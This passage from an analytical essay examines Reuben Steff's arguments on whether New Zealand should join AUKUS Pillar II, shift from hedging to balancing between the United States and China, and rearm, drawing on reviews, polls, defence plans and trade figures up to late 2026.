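His premises were already true in 2023. The United States had persuaded allies to reject Chinese 5G and, with Japan and the Netherlands, had cut off exports of the most sophisticated computer chips to China. He predicts that the spheres will harden and that New Zealand's chance to secure access will not last. His chapter on small states describes the same mechanism but treats dependence on a great power as a danger. Here he treats some dependence as unavoidable and advises New Zealand to choose its supplier early.

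New Zealand probably did not have the offer Steff described. He wrote that the country was "being offered an opportunity", and in July 2023 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the door was open. But the NZ Herald reported that the partners wanted "runs on the board" among themselves before they admitted anyone else. In 2024 the foreign minister, Winston Peters, said New Zealand had received no invitation. Joining was still possible in July 2025, when officials were discussing possible projects with the partners.

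The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's newest models is a better test of Steff's argument that joining AUKUS would protect New Zealand's high-tech access as a whole. The order covered Britons and Australians as well as New Zealanders, so AUKUS membership did not protect access to these commercial models. Members might still receive military technology that outsiders could not get.

Many New Zealanders would not choose Steff's sphere in any case. In a November 2025 poll of 1,016 people, 35 per cent named China as more important for the country's future access to advanced technology and AI, and 19 per cent named the United States. The 16-point gap is well beyond sampling error, which would be about 4 points for a random sample of that size. A government joining Pillar II to gain technology would therefore have to explain why China was not the obvious supplier. The poll does not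 establish which country will have the better technology, however, and the defence force could hardly buy Chinese systems whatever the public thinks.

Robert Patman, a professor of international relations at Otago, rejects the division into two camps. In *New Zealand's foreign policy dilemma*, a 2023 article for the South China Morning Post, he argues that China depends too heavily on Western markets to be a "systemic" threat to liberal democracies. Many of the 40 or so Indo-Pacific states are wary of China, but they do not see themselves as pawns in its contest with AUKUS. He thinks New Zealand's main interest is stronger international rules, which Pillar II would do little to advance. In *Problems with Pillar Two, identity*, de Jong and Patman add that AUKUS has no strategy for other threats to those rules, including Russian expansion, a paralysed United Nations and America's habit of exempting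 itself from the rules.

Patman is too relaxed about China. Steff's article lists Norway, Sweden, Australia and South Korea as targets of Chinese economic retaliation, so dependence on trade has not stopped Beijing from using trade as a weapon. Patman's stronger argument is that joining would make it harder for New Zealand to disagree with Washington, but staying out may not preserve much independence either. *Is NZ defence and intelligence policy aligning with AUKUS*, from the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs, warns that connecting surveillance systems to allied networks can create lasting technical and political dependence even without formal membership.

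### Betting on the stronger side

Steff's last argument is about what he sees as a rivalry between an American-led coalition and a looser grouping of China, Russia and Iran. Because Australia is New Zealand's only military ally and the United States is a very close partner, Wellington will eventually have to show which side it is on. If a new cold war has begun, he writes, "it might pay to bet on the most powerful and dynamic side", meaning the United States and Australia.

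About 30 per cent of New Zealand's exports go to China, and Steff accepts that joining Pillar II could severely damage that trade. If China cut its purchases by a fifth, New Zealand would lose 6 per cent of its total exports until it found other customers. Steff thinks that making the right long-term bet matters more, but he does not estimate how likely retaliation is or how long it would last. In his 2024 article he calls the trade dependency "perceived", which suggests that he thinks people exaggerate it.

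The evidence Steff gives in 2023 does not fully support his conclusion. Most of it describes how fast China is arming. China's military spending grew tenfold between 1990 and 2020, and in the four years to 2018 it launched more naval vessels than the combined fleets of Britain, India, Spain, Taiwan and Germany. He also says China may have 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 2030, though he probably means warheads, which the Pentagon was forecasting. These figures are good reasons to worry about China, but they give little reason to be confident that the United States will remain the stronger side.

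The 2024 article makes a stronger argument. It presents AUKUS as part of a regional effort to restore the balance of power after China's build-up, and says the pact may strengthen deterrence. Realists distinguish between joining the strongest side and balancing against a threatening one, and Steff had moved from the first towards the second. This argument does not require New Zealand to pick the winner, but it does require New Zealand's membership to affect Beijing's calculations, and for a country of that size the effect would be small.

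The 2023 article leaves out the security dilemma, which was central to Steff's early work. He does not ask whether AUKUS, like American missile defence, might lead China to build more dangerous weapons. He mentions a regional arms race but treats it as a reason to join. Pillar II also includes developing hypersonic missiles, and Steff had once suggested that New Zealand try to ban their testing. New Zealand could decline to work on them, and in 2024 officials were checking whether Pillar II was consistent with the country's disarmament policy.

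*Why New Zealand should not join AUKUS Pillar II* (Sinclair, 2025) bases its case on New Zealand's influence in the Pacific rather than the usual objections about independence and nuclear policy. Oliver Sinclair, a lawyer studying international relations, argues that New Zealand has earned trust in the region through its Māori and Pasifika communities, and that larger powers cannot buy that trust. He cites surveys in which 63 per cent of Tongans trusted New Zealand most as a partner, ahead of Australia, the United States and China, and 95 per cent of Samoans called its influence positive.

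The surveys show that New Zealand has something to lose, but not that joining would cause the loss. A better test would be whether Pacific trust in Australia fell after it helped to found AUKUS, but Sinclair gives no figures on that. His argument still reveals a gap in Steff's. Steff describes what New Zealand would gain from three large partners but says little about its value to them. Its good standing with the island states is probably part of that value.

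### The decision after the 2026 election

Officials expected a decision in 2024, but it did not come. Peters said the government was "a long way" from being able to decide, though he thought it would be "utterly irresponsible" not to consider the idea (Defsec's *Foreign Minister Peters lambasts AUKUS Pillar 2 detractors in NZIIA speech*). In August 2025 Prime Minister Christopher Luxon was still "exploring" with the partners how New Zealand might take part (The Diplomat, 2025).

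Voters had not pressed for a decision on joining Pillar II. In a 2024 poll cited by the defence ministry, 44 per cent supported exploring Pillar II and 22 per cent opposed it, but 45 per cent had never heard of AUKUS.

The election of 7 November 2026 left the question open. The Lowy Institute's *New Zealand's foreign policy could change* (2026), published two days later, reported that National and its partners had just enough seats to govern but could lose one or two as officials counted the remaining 400,000 votes. Labour had a more complicated route to power. In 2024 it had called Pillar II an attempt to contain China and questioned whether joining would be wise, so a Labour-led government would be less likely to join. 1News' *New NZ First MP hedges on if BNZ buyback is a good* (2026) reported that coalition negotiations were continuing on 29 November and that a policy of Peters's New Zealand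 First party was under discussion. The choice therefore falls to the next government, more than three and a half years after Steff warned that the opportunity might not last.

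## New Zealand between the United States and China: his book and commentary, 2024 to 2026

Steff thinks New Zealand began moving from hedging to balancing well before AUKUS existed. Joining Pillar II would be one step in that change. A state hedges when it keeps good relations with rival powers to avoid committing to either. Balancing, which Steff had already studied in the cases of Russia and China, means arming or finding partners against a threat. The South China Morning Post's *Hedging on China's rise* adds a third possibility, bandwagoning, in which a smaller country joins the rising power to share the rewards.

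New Zealand looked to Australia and the United States for security and to China for export markets. Steff (2021), in *The Biden Administration and New Zealand's Strategic Options*, called this asymmetric hedging and discussed it alongside two alternatives, tight alignment with Five Eyes and armed neutrality.

### From hedging to balancing

Steff published his argument about the change in *The Pacific Review* in 2024. The New Zealand Institute of International Affairs (NZIIA) had hosted a talk with the same title in November 2023. Its summary, *Our region is now a strategic theatre* (2023), divides the change into phases. From 2010 New Zealand deepened its ties with Washington, which Steff calls "pre-balancing". It then balanced actively by buying advanced aircraft, cooperating in space and joining naval manoeuvres, and used softer methods in the Pacific. The strategy documents of August 2023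 began a second round of pre-balancing that pointed to a rebuilt defence force.

The best evidence comes from the Pacific islands, as Steff (2023) describes in *Strategic competition in the South Pacific and its implications for New Zealand*. In April 2022 China signed a security agreement with Solomon Islands that could lead to a military presence there. China's foreign minister then asked ten island countries to sign a pact covering policing and cyber security, but had to settle for narrower agreements with individual countries. Only a few years earlier, New Zealand had regarded China as a possible security partner in the region. In June 2023 New Zealand signed a military agreement with Fiji, and in August its new defence policy set "a primary defence goal" of preventing states that don't share its interests and values from establishing a military presence nearby. That description most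 obviously fits China, and a government still trying to avoid commitment would be very unlikely to adopt such a goal.

The Poseidon aircraft are weaker evidence, because they replaced Orions that New Zealand had flown since the 1960s, and a country with so much ocean to patrol would have needed replacements whatever China did. Omara made a similar objection to Steff's account of Russian missiles. "Pre-balancing" is also a loose category, because almost any closer contact with Washington can count as preparation.

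According to the NZIIA summary of Steff's talk, New Zealand was still managing its relationships with the United States and China "within an asymmetric hedging strategy". *The End of New Zealand's Asymmetrical Hedge*, a 2024 article by Nicholas Ross Smith, takes much the same view. Smith thinks China still mattered too much to New Zealand for its policy to count as balancing, but that New Zealand would probably abandon its hedge if the room for it kept shrinking. The government has since moved further towards balancing. An article on The Forge, an Australian military education website, lists military cooperation with India, a defence agreement with the Philippines and patrols flown from Japan. New Zealand is now probably best described as balancing in defence and hedging in trade.

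Steff left the security dilemma out of his AUKUS article in April 2023 but had returned to it by October. He described a "tit-for-tat" cycle in which the United States made a military agreement with Papua New Guinea, apparently in response to China's ties with neighbouring Solomon Islands. The Solomons' leader then suggested that his country might need armed forces too. Steff feared that the South Pacific could become a "shatterbelt", a region pulled apart by competing great powers, as Southeast Asia was during the Cold War. He advised New Zealand to make clear to Beijing that its military response depended on China's behaviour. This advice is sensible but hard to follow convincingly, because a frigate bought in response to China will serve for decades even if China changes course.

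### The book's argument

*New Zealand's Geopolitics and the US-China Competition* (2025) puts this history into a realist framework. In a review for *Contemporary Southeast Asia*, Jim Rolfe (2026), a senior fellow at the Centre for Strategic Studies in Wellington, writes that Steff dates the rivalry to the early 2010s, when China sought a sphere of influence and modernised its forces and the United States responded. Steff accepts that states cooperate but holds that they must ultimately rely on themselves for security. He quotes Waltz's view that conflict "is bound to occur".

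Steff believes China wants to control the South China Sea and all three "island chains", lines that strategists draw through the islands of the Pacific. The first runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. On some maps the third ends at New Zealand, so Chinese control of it would bring the rivalry to the country's coast. He argues that Beijing could then send forces across the Pacific and exploit its natural resources. His main conclusion is that every state in the region needs a coherent strategy for the consequences.

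Rolfe says the book portrays the United States as good but flawed and China as bad but increasingly powerful. If that is fair, Steff has departed a little from his theory, because Waltz's kind of realism expects any rising power to seek more influence over its neighbours, whether its government is good or bad.

Steff says the US–China rivalry "has the makings of a Second Cold War". One reason is that it is multidimensional and involves more than weapons. Another, which he gave in a talk that the NZIIA advertised as *Are we all realists now?* (2024), is that rival security orders are forming, with Washington consolidating a largely liberal democratic group against a deepening partnership between China and Russia. The Cold War comparison is useful for the military rivalry but poor for the economic one, because the Soviet and American blocs traded little with each other, whereas China is New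 Zealand's largest customer. Steff also says that the world increasingly has several centres of power, which does not fit easily with a contest between two.

In a 2026 review for the *Professional Journal of the Royal New Zealand Navy*, Andrew Wierzbicki, a retired defence ministry official, praises the book's attention to the sea. New Zealand's trade depends on shipping through the South China Sea, where China asserts its authority and the United States resists. Steff also expects competition over Antarctica's resources. Wierzbicki writes that the ban on exploiting them comes up for renewal in 2048, but the ban does not expire then. From that year, any of the Antarctic Treaty's voting members can call for a review, which gives governments a reason to position themselves early.

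In his book, Steff no longer treats hedging as one of the main options. He makes the case for tight alignment with Five Eyes in one chapter and for "Armed Neutrality and Comprehensive National Resilience" in the next. An armed neutral joins no alliance but keeps forces strong enough to deter an attack, as Sweden did during the Cold War. Resilience presumably covers the supplies of fuel, fertiliser and medicines that Steff worried about in 2020.

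It is unclear which option Steff prefers. Wierzbicki says he proposes armed neutrality. But in 2024 Steff was also urging New Zealand to join AUKUS Pillar II, which a neutral country could hardly do, and in his articles since then he has assumed close partnerships. He may have meant each of the two chapters to make the best case for its option. Armed neutrality would be harder to pay for, because New Zealand would lose the help of larger allies, and it was then spending only a little over 1 per cent of GDP on defence.

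AI and other new technologies seem less prominent here than in Steff's earlier work. None of the nine chapter titles mentions them, and neither Wierzbicki nor Rolfe, in his 2026 review, discusses AI. Steff did raise the subject in his 2025 interview with BusinessDesk, arguing that New Zealand needed partners, and so should choose alignment over neutrality, because it could not create the most advanced military technologies on its own.

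### Rolfe's praise and criticism

Rolfe reviewed the book twice. In the July/August 2025 issue of the NZIIA's *New Zealand International Review*, he called it "a book that any scholar would be proud to have written", a line the publisher now uses in its advertising. He also found it comprehensive, readable and consistent in its theory. In his 2026 review, he still admired the detailed account of China's rise and of New Zealand's approach to security, but he found three main weaknesses.

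Rolfe's most important criticism is that Steff neglects other ways of thinking about security. Rolfe says Steff leaves smaller states a binary choice between accepting Chinese dominance and resisting it. Theorists of interdependence would look for arrangements in which both sides gain more from cooperation than conflict. Rolfe thinks their approach would suit the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) better than realism does. Steff gives ASEAN little space because he thinks it lacks depth, but Rolfe suspects that Steff dismisses it too easily because it is not a military pact.

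Rolfe's "binary" is too strong, because the book includes armed neutrality as a third course between submitting to China and joining a coalition against it. In his October 2023 article, Steff had also called for "an expansive conception of security" that would include the environment, the economy and the way countries are governed. However, he wanted these concerns addressed alongside military ones, as part of a joint response with like-minded partners. Armed neutrality is also a realist policy, since it assumes that a state must protect itself, so all the choices Steff offers rest on the same theory.

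The behaviour of other small states supports Rolfe. According to Chatham House, many Pacific and Southeast Asian countries are still hedging, and New Zealand could lose credibility with them if it visibly joined one camp. Their example shows that a small state can put off choosing a side for a long time, but it is less useful as a guide for New Zealand, which could lose its place in Five Eyes and its military alliance with Australia.

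Rolfe's second complaint is about editing. He suspects that some of the facts are there only to show that Steff did the research.

Rolfe's third point is that the book may already be out of date, because Donald Trump's second administration might accept a world divided into spheres of influence and concede China's claims to one. Rolfe thinks it more likely that states will cooperate on particular problems as the need arises. In *Trump's new security strategy exposes the limits of NZ's 'softly-softly' diplomacy*, Robert Patman of Otago calls the new American strategy a decisive break and a problem for a New Zealand government that has been moving closer to Washington.

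Steff's option of tight alignment would lose much of its value if the United States left the western Pacific to China, while neutrality and self-reliance would become more attractive. His basic claim that New Zealand must prepare for a more dangerous region would still hold, and might even look stronger.

### Distance and the Japanese option

In June 2026, Steff argued that New Zealand can no longer rely on distance to keep it safe. *Distance can no longer be NZ's defence strategy* (Steff, 2026) gives two main pieces of evidence. The first is the DF-27, a Chinese ballistic missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, which he says could reach the New Zealand mainland "with further refinement". The second is the live-fire exercise that Chinese warships held in the Tasman Sea in 2025, below an air route between Australia and New Zealand. He says they gave no warning, contrary to regional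 custom. He also cites several encounters between Chinese and other military aircraft, including one in April 2026 in which China accused a New Zealand surveillance plane of harassment.

The exercise is stronger evidence about New Zealand's position than the missile, because it actually happened and because ships can threaten trade without attacking New Zealand's mainland. The northern tip of New Zealand is roughly 8,700 kilometres from the nearest part of the Chinese mainland, so even at its longest range the DF-27 would fall about 700 kilometres short. China's intercontinental missiles could already reach the country, so a longer-range DF-27 would matter mainly if it carried a conventional warhead, which a government would be readier to use than a nuclear one.

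Steff proposes closer defence ties with Japan, which has decades of experience with North Korean missiles and Chinese military pressure and can now export advanced weapons. New Zealand has to replace its two Anzac-class frigates, and the candidates include Japan's Mogami class and Britain's Type 31. The Mogami is heavily automated, which suits a navy short of sailors. Australia is acquiring 11 of them, so if New Zealand bought the Mogami, it would join an existing network for training and repairs.

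In the same article, Steff points out that choosing a ship also means choosing a supplier of spare parts and software for several decades. He had warned small states about this dependence in his chapter on AI, and here he tries to manage it by adding a partner. Japan is much closer than Britain, and he thinks this proximity could be critical in a crisis. However, in a war over Taiwan the Japanese navy would probably need those parts itself, so the Australian half of the network may be worth more to New Zealand than the Japanese half.

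### The Defence Capability Plan and the October lectures

The government had already accepted much of this diagnosis. When Defence Minister Judith Collins launched the Defence Capability Plan in April 2025, she said that distance "certainly is no longer any protection for New Zealand", as the Shepparton News reported. The plan covers 15 years, according to the NZIIA (2025). It includes new helicopters, uncrewed boats and aircraft, and more missiles for the navy. It also prioritises interoperability with Australia, and the newspaper expected the two countries to buy the same class of frigate. The Mogami would therefore fit both the plan and Steff's proposal.

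Steff disagrees with the government about how fast to raise defence spending. The plan commits NZ$12 billion over four years, NZ$9 billion of it new, and aims to raise defence spending from just over 1 per cent of GDP to more than 2 per cent in eight years. For the share to double in that time, defence spending would have to grow about 9 per cent a year faster than the economy. That is fast for most government budgets, but Steff notes that the government recognised in 2021 that the region was becoming more dangerous. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was harsher, calling the 2 per cent target "freeloading" and urging allies to spend 3.5 per cent.

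Steff was due to lecture on the subject on 13 and 14 October 2026, shortly before the election. The announcement, Lectures NZ's *New Zealand's Strategic (in)Security* (2026), describes three connected problems: technology, defence and weaknesses at home. It says AI and other advanced technologies "are dissolving geographical distance" while New Zealand runs "an industrial-age government in an intelligence age". It also says the country has fewer strategic choices than it thinks, and less and less time to make them.

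The announcement does not explain how AI dissolves distance. It probably means that AI makes it easier to attack computer networks or spread propaganda from far away, though the internet had made both possible long before. In 2018 Steff had welcomed distance mattering less, because New Zealand could obtain AI without shipping machinery across the world.

Like Steff, John Howard, a retired major general, complains about slow government. In a report he presented with Hartwich and Drury in the April 2026 webinar *God Defend New Zealand*, he criticised New Zealand's "industrial-age acquisition model", the way the country buys military equipment. His criticism is easier to test than Steff's phrase because anyone can measure how long a purchase takes.

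The announcement also lists stagnant productivity, the emigration of skilled people and limited material resilience as constraints on strategy, but leaves out trade with China. An analysis in Asia Times focuses on that trade. New Zealand exported NZ$20.85 billion of goods and services to China in 2024, about a fifth of its total exports. Losing a fifth of those sales would cost about NZ$4.2 billion a year, nearly twice the defence plan's NZ$2.25 billion a year in new money.

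This dependence is consistent with Steff's diagnosis, because a country that relies on a potential adversary for a fifth of its exports is less secure. But it also limits what New Zealand can do. Faster rearmament aimed openly at China would risk some of the income needed to pay for it, and neutrality would not remove the problem, since China could still restrict trade with a neutral country. The exposure can shrink, however. By another figure in the same analysis, probably for goods alone, exports to China fell about 11 per cent, from NZ$20.1 billion in 2022 to NZ$17.8 billion in 2024.
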